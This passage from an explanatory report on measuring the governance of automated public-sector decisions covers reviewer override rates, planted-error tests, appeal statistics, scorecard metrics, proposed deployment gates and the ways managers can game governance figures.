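A high override rate can mean careful review or random decisions, and a low one can mean an excellent model or reviewers who approve everything. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Without knowing which recommendations were right, we can't tell whether the judges corrected the tool or made new mistakes in the other 30% of cases.

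A target for overrides would make matters worse, because caseworkers could meet it by rejecting flags at random. A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating. If it falls from 50% to 20% in a month, the model may have improved, or the office may have lost staff.

### Tests of whether review works

**Planted errors.** The office can put false flags into caseworkers' normal queue, using closed files whose correct outcome it knows, and count how many they reject. Staff should know that tests take place but not which files are tests, and the office must make sure no test affects a real payment. In its assurance case, the office reported that caseworkers caught 18 of 20 false flags. With so few tests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Planted errors also need to be rare. In the mammogram experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, and reviewers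 who see that many errors may become more alert than in ordinary work.

In a variation that isolates the model's influence, caseworkers record a provisional decision before they see the score and a final one afterwards. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes automation bias as the rate at which people abandon a correct first judgement after seeing wrong advice. If caseworkers were right at first on 50 falsely flagged files and then changed their minds on 10, the rate would be 20%.

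In a blind second decision, another experienced caseworker decides a random sample of real cases without seeing the score or the first decision. The sample should include flagged claims that were cleared as well as payments that were stopped. For example, the second caseworkers might find that 36 of 300 stops were wrong and that 30 of 300 cleared claims should have been stopped. Some of these differences may be ordinary disagreement, so the office should have two people decide part of the sample independently and a third settle any disputes.

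**Accuracy in agreement and disagreement.** In these results, caseworkers were right in 88% of the cases where they agreed with the model and 90% of those where they disagreed. If they had been right in fewer than half of their disagreements, the office would have made fewer mistakes by following every flag. That comparison treats a wrongly stopped payment and a missed overpayment as equally serious, although a wrongly stopped payment can leave a claimant without money for rent. Results for individual caseworkers can also be useful if there are enough cases. *Man and machine*, for example, cites research in which only some judges did better than the algorithm.

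**Time per case.** Auditors can use logs to detect reviews that didn't happen, since nobody can read a claim form and a three-page letter in 20 seconds. Logs are much less useful for showing that a review was good. In the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, although wrong suggestions cut their accuracy by half. Auditors should use short times to choose which files to re-examine, but shouldn't be reassured by longer ones.

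### What appeals reveal

Appeals give the invented office another way to find its mistakes, but only in decisions that people challenge. Of the 3,000 claimants whose payments the office stopped, 300 appeal and 120 win. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that the office or a tribunal reverses, is 40%.

The blind review found that 12% of all stops were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 16%. The reversal rate among appeals was higher, at 40%, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Of the 3,000 stops, 12% is 360, so even if every reversal corrected a real mistake, appeals fixed only a third of the wrong stops. That leaves about 240 people who wrongly lost their payments and never got them back, though given the size of the sample, the number could be anywhere from about 120 to 360.

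The overturn rate can also move in the wrong direction. The table shows what might happen if the office made the same 360 mistakes but changed how hard it is to appeal:

| Appeals procedure | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate | Wrong stops corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 300 | 120 | 40% | 33% |
| Simple form sent with every decision | 900 | 270 | 30% | 75% |
| Long form and a short deadline | 30 | 24 | 80% | 7% |

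The simple form more than doubles the number of mistakes corrected but lowers the overturn rate. An office could also lower the rate by rejecting more appeals. The share of wrong stops that appeals correct is a better measure, but calculating it requires the blind review.

The office should record why each appeal succeeded. If the claimant sent a payslip that the caseworker had never seen, the stop may have been reasonable on the evidence available. In case 41,207, the claimant's denial was already in the file, so the reversal points to a failure of review.

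### Appeals against US health insurers

Few people appeal even when most appeals succeed. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, and often require approval before paying for treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials appealed. Appeals therefore changed about 380,000 decisions, or 9% of all denials, while some 3.6 million denials went unchallenged.

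These figures cover both human and automated denials, so they can't show how often AI wrongly denies care or whether it does so more often than people.

These figures also don't show that four-fifths of all denials were wrong. KFF notes that a successful appeal may mean only that the original request lacked some paperwork. Even then, the patient may have waited longer for treatment. Rates also vary widely between insurers. Members of Kaiser plans appealed 1.6% of denials and won 51% of those appeals, while appeals against Centene succeeded 95.5% of the time. Centene may have made more mistakes, received more incomplete requests, or been more willing to reverse its decisions.

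The agency that runs Medicare began a pilot in 2026 to collect figures for individual plans and services, which should show where denials are most common. To estimate how many denials are wrong, it would also need doctors to review a random sample of those that nobody appealed, without telling them what the insurer had decided.

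## Choosing, calculating and combining governance metrics

The invented benefits office could lower its overturn rate by rejecting more appeals, and many other numbers about governance can mislead in similar ways. Managers and legislators still need them because they can't read every file. A governance metric is a defined number that shows whether controls exist, work or prevent harm. An organisation should decide which of these it wants to measure before it collects data.

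### Four kinds of metric

| Kind | Invented example | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | All 12 systems have a written appeals procedure | Staff have a procedure to follow | Whether they follow it |
| Timeliness | The office answers 92% of appeals within 30 days | Staff do the work on time | Whether the answers are right |
| Effectiveness | Caseworkers reject 18 of 20 planted false flags | The control catches errors when tested | Whether claimants suffer less harm |
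| Harm | The office wrongly stops 60 payments per 10,000 claims | How often the system hurts people in this way | Which control failed |

Existence metrics are the easiest to collect. Loupe (2026), in *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?*, reports that 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their audit plans. This figure counts plans, so it doesn't measure how thorough the assessments are or what they find. *AI in the Audit Room* (Klokner, 2026) reports that most organisations have an AI policy but far fewer test whether it works, and that internal auditors often discover errors only after the output has reached the board, a regulator or the public.

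An existence metric is more informative when the answer is no. An office without an appeals procedure can't be correcting mistakes through appeals, but having a procedure doesn't show that the office uses it to correct mistakes.

Harm metrics matter most to claimants, but they can change for reasons unrelated to governance. If a recession adds thousands of claimants with irregular incomes, wrongful stops may rise even though every control works as well as before. Effectiveness metrics help to find out whether a control failure caused the rise.

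Information security specialists have long used a similar classification. Pearson IT Certification's *Security Metrics Development and Implementation Based on NIST Directives* lists three types of metric from NIST, the US standards agency, covering whether controls are in place, what results they produce, and how security events affect the organisation. NIST's newer guidance, *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), devotes a volume to identifying and selecting measures. For AI decisions, timeliness deserves its own category, because an assessment finished a year after launch comes too late for people already affected by the system's decisions.

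### Defining the numbers

Meng (2026), in *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres*, counts a metric as auditable only if it has a definition, a data source, a frequency and a threshold. The definition should include a numerator and a denominator, or two competent people may calculate different figures from the same records. Eight metrics would be enough for most organisations to start with:

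| Metric | Numerator, or time measured | Denominator, or cases covered | Source | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed before deployment | High-impact systems whose independent assessment was complete before their first live decision | All high-impact systems in use | Inventory, signed assessments, decision logs | Quarterly |
| Correct replays | Sampled decisions that replay correctly | All sampled decisions, including any without a record | Random sample drawn by the auditor | Quarterly |
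| Time to detect | Days from a fault's first effect to its discovery | Every fault found in the period | Decision records, incident log | Monthly |
| Time to contain | Days from discovery until the fault stops affecting people | Every fault found in the period | Incident log, outside records | Monthly |
| Overdue findings | Open audit findings past their original deadline | All open findings | The auditor's own list | Monthly |
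| Waivers and reclassifications | Systems that received a waiver or lost the high-impact label | All systems that had the label at any time in the period | Comparison of successive inventories | Quarterly |
| Confirmed wrongful decisions | Decisions that an appeal or review found wrong, × 10,000 | All decisions in the period | Appeals, reviews, decision log | Quarterly |
| Time to remedy | Days from a wrongful decision to full redress | Every confirmed wrongful decision, including those not yet put right | Payment records | Monthly |

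*Towards Trustworthy AI in Critical Systems* (De Santis and Esposito) matches similar metrics to the duties in the EU AI Act, such as the completeness of the audit trail and how long a person takes to intervene. It also suggests a "human-in-the-loop rate", which is a weaker metric because it would count a caseworker who approves everything as being in the loop.

Small details in how a metric is defined can change the result a lot. Suppose an auditor samples 200 decisions to replay, of which 180 give the original result, eight give a different result and 12 have no record. The correct figure is 90% (180 ÷ 200), because a missing record counts as a failure. An office that leaves out the missing records can report 96% (180 ÷ 188).

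The rate of wrongful decisions can have more than one reasonable denominator. Appeals at the benefits office confirmed 120 wrongful stops, or 400 per 10,000 stops and 20 per 10,000 claims. The higher figure is more useful to someone whose payment has just stopped, and the lower one to someone about to apply. Both leave out mistakes that nobody appealed, so the office should also publish the blind review's estimate of 360 wrongful stops, or 60 per 10,000 claims.

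For time to remedy, the choice of starting point matters most. In case 41,207, the office stopped the payment on 12 March, lost the appeal on 9 April and repaid the money on 21 April. The office could report 12 days by counting from the appeal decision, but the claimant went without the money for 40. The metric also needs to include unfinished cases. If 70 of 100 people got their money back within 20 days and 30 are still waiting after 90, an average over completed cases would be 20 days or less. The share of all 100 who got full redress within 30 days of the wrongful decision would be 70%, which counts the people still waiting as not yet repaid.

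### An Australian fault that outlasted a pause

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises jobseekers who don't meet conditions such as attending interviews. It uses fixed rules rather than a learned model, but a fault in an AI system would raise the same measurement problems. The Australian news agency AAP reports that a 2022 law required a person to consider jobseekers' circumstances before deciding whether to alter their payments. But the software kept cancelling payments automatically, and 964 people lost theirs over about 27 months, between April 2022 and July 2024.

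Brotherhood of St. Laurence's *Urgent employment services reform needed to address compliance failings and restore trust* (2025) reports that errors cancelled another 45 people's payments after the government had introduced a pause. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* attributes those 45 to decisions under a different section of the law. An organisation that records a fault as contained on the day it orders a pause could therefore be wrong. It should wait until independent records, such as the treasury's list of payments, show no new cases by any route.

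Repairing the software and compensating the people it harmed also take different amounts of time, so a single "time to resolve" metric would mix up the two delays. Shepparton News reports that many recipients had to work hard to recover their money, including by producing detailed historical documents. The system has been paused since 2025, and the head of the department told a Senate committee that fixing it would take a long time.

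### An invented scorecard

The invented benefits office belongs to a department with 12 high-impact systems, which together make or inform a million decisions a year. The department's scorecard might look like this:

| Metric | Result for the year | Limit | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed before deployment | 9 of 12 systems (75%) | 100% | Owner of each system |
| Correct replays | 180 of 200 (90%) | Fewer than 8 failures | Head of engineering |
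| Time to detect | Median 21 days, longest 140 | 30 days for any fault | Head of operations |
| Time to contain | Median 2 days, longest 9 | 3 days for any fault | Head of operations |
| Overdue findings | 6 of 40 (15%) | No serious finding overdue | Head of the department |
| Waivers and reclassifications | 3 of 14 systems (21%) | Outside review of each one | Head of internal audit |
| Confirmed wrongful decisions | 1,500, or 15 per 10,000 | 10 per 10,000 | Owner of each system |
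| Full redress within 30 days | 1,020 of 1,500 people (68%) | 95% | Head of appeals |

The 75% in the first row looks respectable, but the three systems that missed their assessments make 700,000 of the million decisions. Coverage by decisions is therefore

decisions by assessed systems ÷ all decisions = 300,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 30%

Both figures are correct. The 75% helps with planning because it shows that three assessments remain to be done, while the 30% shows how few decisions have been protected by an assessment. But when systems are weighted by their number of decisions, one that advises on removing 500 children from their families would hardly affect the total. The scorecard should therefore also name the three unassessed systems.

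The row on waivers and reclassifications helps explain the coverage figure. The department began the year with 14 high-impact systems and removed the label from two that had never been assessed. Without that change, coverage would have been 64% (9 ÷ 14). The reclassifications may have been justified, but they improved the figure without any new assessment, so someone outside the team should review them. Waivers need watching for the same reason. They were rare when US agencies' deadline passed in April 2026, but Anex-Ries told FedScoop that they could indicate how well agencies are managing risk.

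The medians also don't show the worst cases. Half of the faults were found within 21 days, but one went unnoticed for 140 days and may have harmed more people than all the others combined.

### Thresholds and the people who must act

As De Santis and Esposito point out, the EU AI Act calls for stricter performance from systems that could do more damage but sets no numerical thresholds, so each organisation must choose and justify its own.

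It is better to base a limit on the harm to be prevented than on last year's average, which is convenient but may reflect a bad year. If most claimants would miss a rent payment after 30 days without benefits, the office should aim to correct mistakes in less than 30 days, regardless of its past performance. Where the department fully controls whether it follows a rule, such as the rule to assess systems before launch, the limit can be 100%.

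Limits on sampled figures have to allow for chance. Suppose the department considers 98% correct replays acceptable and samples 200 decisions. If the true rate is exactly 98%, it should expect about four failures and would see eight or more only about 5% of the time. If the true rate fell to 94%, it would see eight or more about 92% of the time, so eight failures is a sensible point at which to start investigating. A single failure in a sample of 20 would be only weak evidence of a problem.

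Every limit needs a named person with a deadline and enough authority to act. In the scorecard, a system's owner has to correct it but also has reasons to keep it running, so someone outside the team should be able to suspend it. Suspension should follow automatically if the deadline passes without a repair or a signed acceptance of the risk, because otherwise doing nothing is the easiest choice.

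Suspending a system that makes hundreds of thousands of decisions could also hurt people by delaying everyone's payments, so the department needs a tested fallback before it sets the limit. The benefits office has an easy fallback, because it can keep paying claimants without using the scores.

### Why more incidents can be good news

A rising number of reported incidents may mean that a system is getting worse or that staff are getting better at finding faults. These invented figures illustrate the second possibility:

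| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that occurred | 100 | 60 |
| Faults that staff found and reported | 20 | 45 |
| Share found | 20% | 75% |
| Faults that nobody found | 80 | 15 |

Reports more than doubled while faults fell by 40%. A department that rewarded managers for low incident counts would have punished them for this improvement, and staff would soon have learned to report less.

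Nobody knows how many faults occurred, but the department can estimate the share it finds by planting harmless test faults or by comparing two independently compiled lists of faults. Comparing two lists of systems can similarly show roughly how many are missing from its inventory. Recording who found each fault also helps. If staff find more faults while complaints and successful appeals fall, detection has probably improved. If all three rise together, the system has probably got worse, unless the department has also made it easier to complain.

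Better detection can also temporarily lengthen the measured time to detect. A team that starts re-examining old decisions may find a fault that began 14 months ago. This year's figures then include a 14-month detection time for a fault that was previously missing from them.

### Combined scores and maturity levels

Boards often ask for one number. Suppose a department gives three systems scores from 0 to 1 for documentation, testing and appeals:

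| Documentation, testing, appeals | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum of 0.5 for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.55 | Fails |
| 0.7, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Passes |
| 1, 1, 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.67 | Fails |

The first two systems have the same average, although people can hardly appeal against the first one's decisions. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the scores' product, penalises the weak score more heavily. But high scores can still compensate for a low one. The third system scores only 0.3 for appeals, yet perfect documentation and testing bring it level with the second.

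Setting a minimum score for each component prevents high scores on some components from making up for a low score on another, so it is the best choice for safeguards that people can't do without. Its drawback is that a tiny difference in one score can decide whether a system passes. If the minimum is 0.5, a system with scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.49 fails while one with three scores of 0.51 passes, and a small measurement error could reverse either result. Reviewers should look at the underlying evidence whenever a score is close to the minimum.

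A maturity model also summarises governance, by placing an organisation at one of several levels, often five, from improvised to continuously improving. The levels can help managers decide what to build next, but they mostly rank procedures rather than results. They are ordered, but nobody has shown that moving from level 1 to 2 is worth as much as moving from 4 to 5, so an average level of 3.4 has no clear meaning.

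Meng's work shows how much a combined score can depend on its weights. Meng rated the gaps in ten requirements from UNICEF's guidance on AI and children, using four equally weighted scales from 1 to 5, and then ranked the requirements. When Meng replaced the equal weights with 5,000 random sets, the new rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.56 with the original. Ignoring ties, this means about ten of the 45 pairs of requirements changed order on average. Meng describes this stability as moderate or better. The ranking is stable enough to inform a discussion of priorities, but not to justify funding the third-ranked requirement and not the fourth.

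### Two deployment gates proposed in 2026

A deployment gate is a rule that lets an organisation use a system only if its scores meet set limits. Muhammad and Yow (2026), in *Risk-Based AI Assurance Framework*, propose one that demands better evidence from riskier systems. They calculate a risk score between 0 and 1:

risk = *α* × (1 − e^(−*k* × likelihood × impact)) + weighted scores for five other factors

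The other factors are the sensitivity of the context, governance obligations, technical exposure, the operating environment, and the risk that remains after safeguards. All the weights add up to 1, and *k* controls how quickly the severity term rises.

Two further scores, traceability and explainability, measure evidence. Traceability is the average of five components, such as version records, logs and reproducibility. Explainability is a weighted average of six, including whether explanations match the model's behaviour and whether people understand them. Critical systems, with a risk score of at least 0.85, need at least 0.80 for traceability and 0.75 for explainability. Systems that are high-risk under the framework, with a risk score from 0.70 to 0.84, need at least 0.70 for both. The minimum falls to 0.60 and then 0.50 for less risky systems.

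There is also a combined "assurance adequacy" score. The published results fit this formula, apart from small differences in rounding:

combined score = √(risk × the lower of traceability and explainability)

| Case | Risk | Traceability | Explainability | Combined | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection in a laboratory | 0.62 | 0.714 | 0.735 | 0.665 | Pilot or controlled rollout |
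| Intrusion detection in a security centre | 0.83 | 0.714 | 0.735 | 0.770 | Deploy with controls |
| Biometric access, weak evidence | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.48 | Block |
| Biometric access, strong evidence | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.814 | Deploy with continuous audits |
| Credit scoring | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.782 | Deploy with controls |

The combined score has a serious flaw. The two intrusion detection cases have identical evidence, yet the riskier one scores higher. Muhammad and Yow present the score as a measure of readiness and write that higher risk lowers it, but their results show the opposite. A manager who ranked systems by this score would favour the riskier of two equally documented systems.

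The gate's decisions don't depend on the combined score, because it checks traceability and explainability against separate minimums. This is the best part of the proposal. But the gate also limits any system with a risk score below 0.30 to a research sandbox, however good its evidence, so an organisation that makes a system safer could lose permission to use it. And neither evidence score measures whether the system's decisions are right. The benefits office could have perfect logs and clear explanations even if 12% of its payment stops were wrong.

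Muhammad and Yow tested their arithmetic on five scenarios, using inputs they specified themselves. They did not test the gate in a real deployment, and they leave the question of whether its decisions predict later incidents to future work.

Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, replaces a yes-or-no gate with five stages: deployable, restricted, reassessment required, escalated governance and blocked. This is a sensible idea, because an organisation can often restrict a system without abandoning it. The benefits office could, for example, stop using the model for people who apply in a second language. Alsayed's score is

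score = *α*(1 − *D*) + *β*(1 − *P*) + *γ*(1 − *N*) + *δ*(1 − *S*)

Here *D* is how much the results of different fairness measures differ for the model. *P* and *N* are the gaps between groups in false positive and false negative rates, and *S* is how sharply *D* changes when the decision threshold moves. The four weights add up to 1. Alsayed applied the method to a face recognition model and two versions of it meant to be fairer. One used balanced samples of the training data, and the other used focal loss, which makes training concentrate on difficult examples.

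| Model | Accuracy | *D* | *P* | *N* | *S* | Score | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 0.68 | 0.304 | 0.694 | 0.42 | 0.48 | Escalated governance |
| Balanced samples | 79.9% | 0.41 | 0.206 | 0.424 | 0.28 | 0.71 | Restricted |
| Focal loss | 75.1% | 0.62 | 0.304 | 0.701 | 0.39 | 0.52 | Reassessment required |

Balanced sampling improved every figure. Focal loss made the model less accurate and slightly widened the gap in false negatives, but the model still moved to a milder stage because the fairness measures disagreed less. Agreement between measures is not good in itself, because they will also agree when a model treats one group badly by every standard.

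Alsayed set the weights by judgement and doesn't publish them. The scores also don't fit the formula unless the weights changed between models, because any non-negative weights that give the original model 0.48 can give the balanced model at most about 0.68, not 0.71. Outsiders can discover this mismatch only because the inputs are public, which is a good reason to publish them. The test used one set of face images, so it offers no evidence that the stages would prevent harm in a working system.

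### Do better metrics mean better outcomes?

Early research on AI governance in the US government mostly counted compliance. For *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho checked in late 2022 whether agencies had met 45 requirements from two executive orders and a law. They confirmed that agencies had met about 27% of the requirements and missed 16%. Public evidence did not show whether agencies had met the other 58%, so the true compliance rate could have been anywhere from 27% to about 84%.

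The count also shows how little an existence metric may reveal. Only five of 41 agencies had published a required plan on regulating AI. The metric would count both the Department of Energy and the Department of Health and Human Services as compliant, although the first had written "None" in every section of its plan and the second had identified 11 relevant laws and four planned regulatory actions.

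More recent evidence on outcomes is thin. Hodge (2026) writes in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* that compliance teams that skip checks on AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine as teams that do them. This is consistent with checks preventing fines, but a careless company may both skip checks and break unrelated rules. The finding also concerns compliance teams' own use of AI, not systems that decide who gets a benefit.

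Meng compared governance scores with how often three policy documents mentioned matters such as auditing and accountability, and found only weak correlations, of 0.21 and 0.40. With ten requirements, even the larger of these could easily be due to chance. A strong correlation with mentions in policy documents would not have shown that children were safer either. Three automated raters had agreed almost perfectly on the scores, but they applied stricter and looser versions of the same rules, and consistent scoring doesn't establish that a score measures anything useful.

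Amsterdam's welfare model had good results on bias before its pilot, but they did not predict what happened in the pilot. This is a clearer negative case, although one city can't settle the general question.

This research does not establish whether organisations with higher governance scores make fewer wrongful decisions, since hardly anyone has tested the link directly. Until someone does, effectiveness metrics are probably the most useful, because an office that measures how many planted errors its caseworkers catch is at least testing whether the control works.

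A large benefits agency could run a direct test by introducing a scorecard with enforceable limits in a randomly chosen half of its offices and leaving the others unchanged. After a year, reviewers who didn't know which offices had the scorecard would re-examine a sample of payment stops from both groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrongful stops from 12% to 8%, they would need about 880 stops from each group, and more if decisions within an office tend to be similar.

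### Gaming and how to limit it

Once managers' budgets or careers depend on a metric, some will improve the number without improving the system. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Managers can do this without being dishonest, because a busy manager will prioritize whatever the board looks at.

The department could raise its assessment coverage without doing any more assessments by splitting each of the nine assessed systems into two inventory entries. It would then have 18 assessed systems out of 21, or 86%. Coverage by decisions would stay at 30%, so reporting both figures would show that the assessments covered no larger a share of decisions. Time to contain a fault can be manipulated too, which is a reason to report it with time to detect. A manager who suspects a fault on 1 March but logs its discovery on 20 March and contains it on 21 March can report a containment time of one day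 instead of 20. The other 19 days are added to the time to detect, so the total time from the start of the fault to its containment doesn't change.

Pairing metrics doesn't help when the records are false, so the auditor also needs random checks. Suppose the department reports that it closed 120 audit findings this year. The auditor picks 30 at random, repeats the original tests and finds that six of the problems remain. About 20% of the closed findings probably need reopening, although with a sample this small the true share could be from about 8% to 39%.

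Someone independent should also recalculate the published figures from the original records rather than from the department's totals. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) did this for President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The White House reported that agencies had completed all 21 requirements in the first stage, but the researchers could verify completion or substantial progress for only 19. In a larger check of 69 requirements, Stanford HAI found 11 still in progress and could not confirm another nine. As with gaps in the AI inventories, missing evidence doesn't prove the claims were false.

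Outsiders can make such checks only if organisations publish their denominators. Lawrence and colleagues found that 76% of 220 agencies and sub-agencies had no public AI inventory, but the share was 57% among 37 large parent agencies. Readers need to know which group each figure covers to interpret it. In 2026, FedScoop reported that the General Services Administration had not had to stop any AI use for breaking the rules on high-impact systems. Its inventory didn't classify uses by risk, so outsiders couldn't tell how many systems those rules covered.
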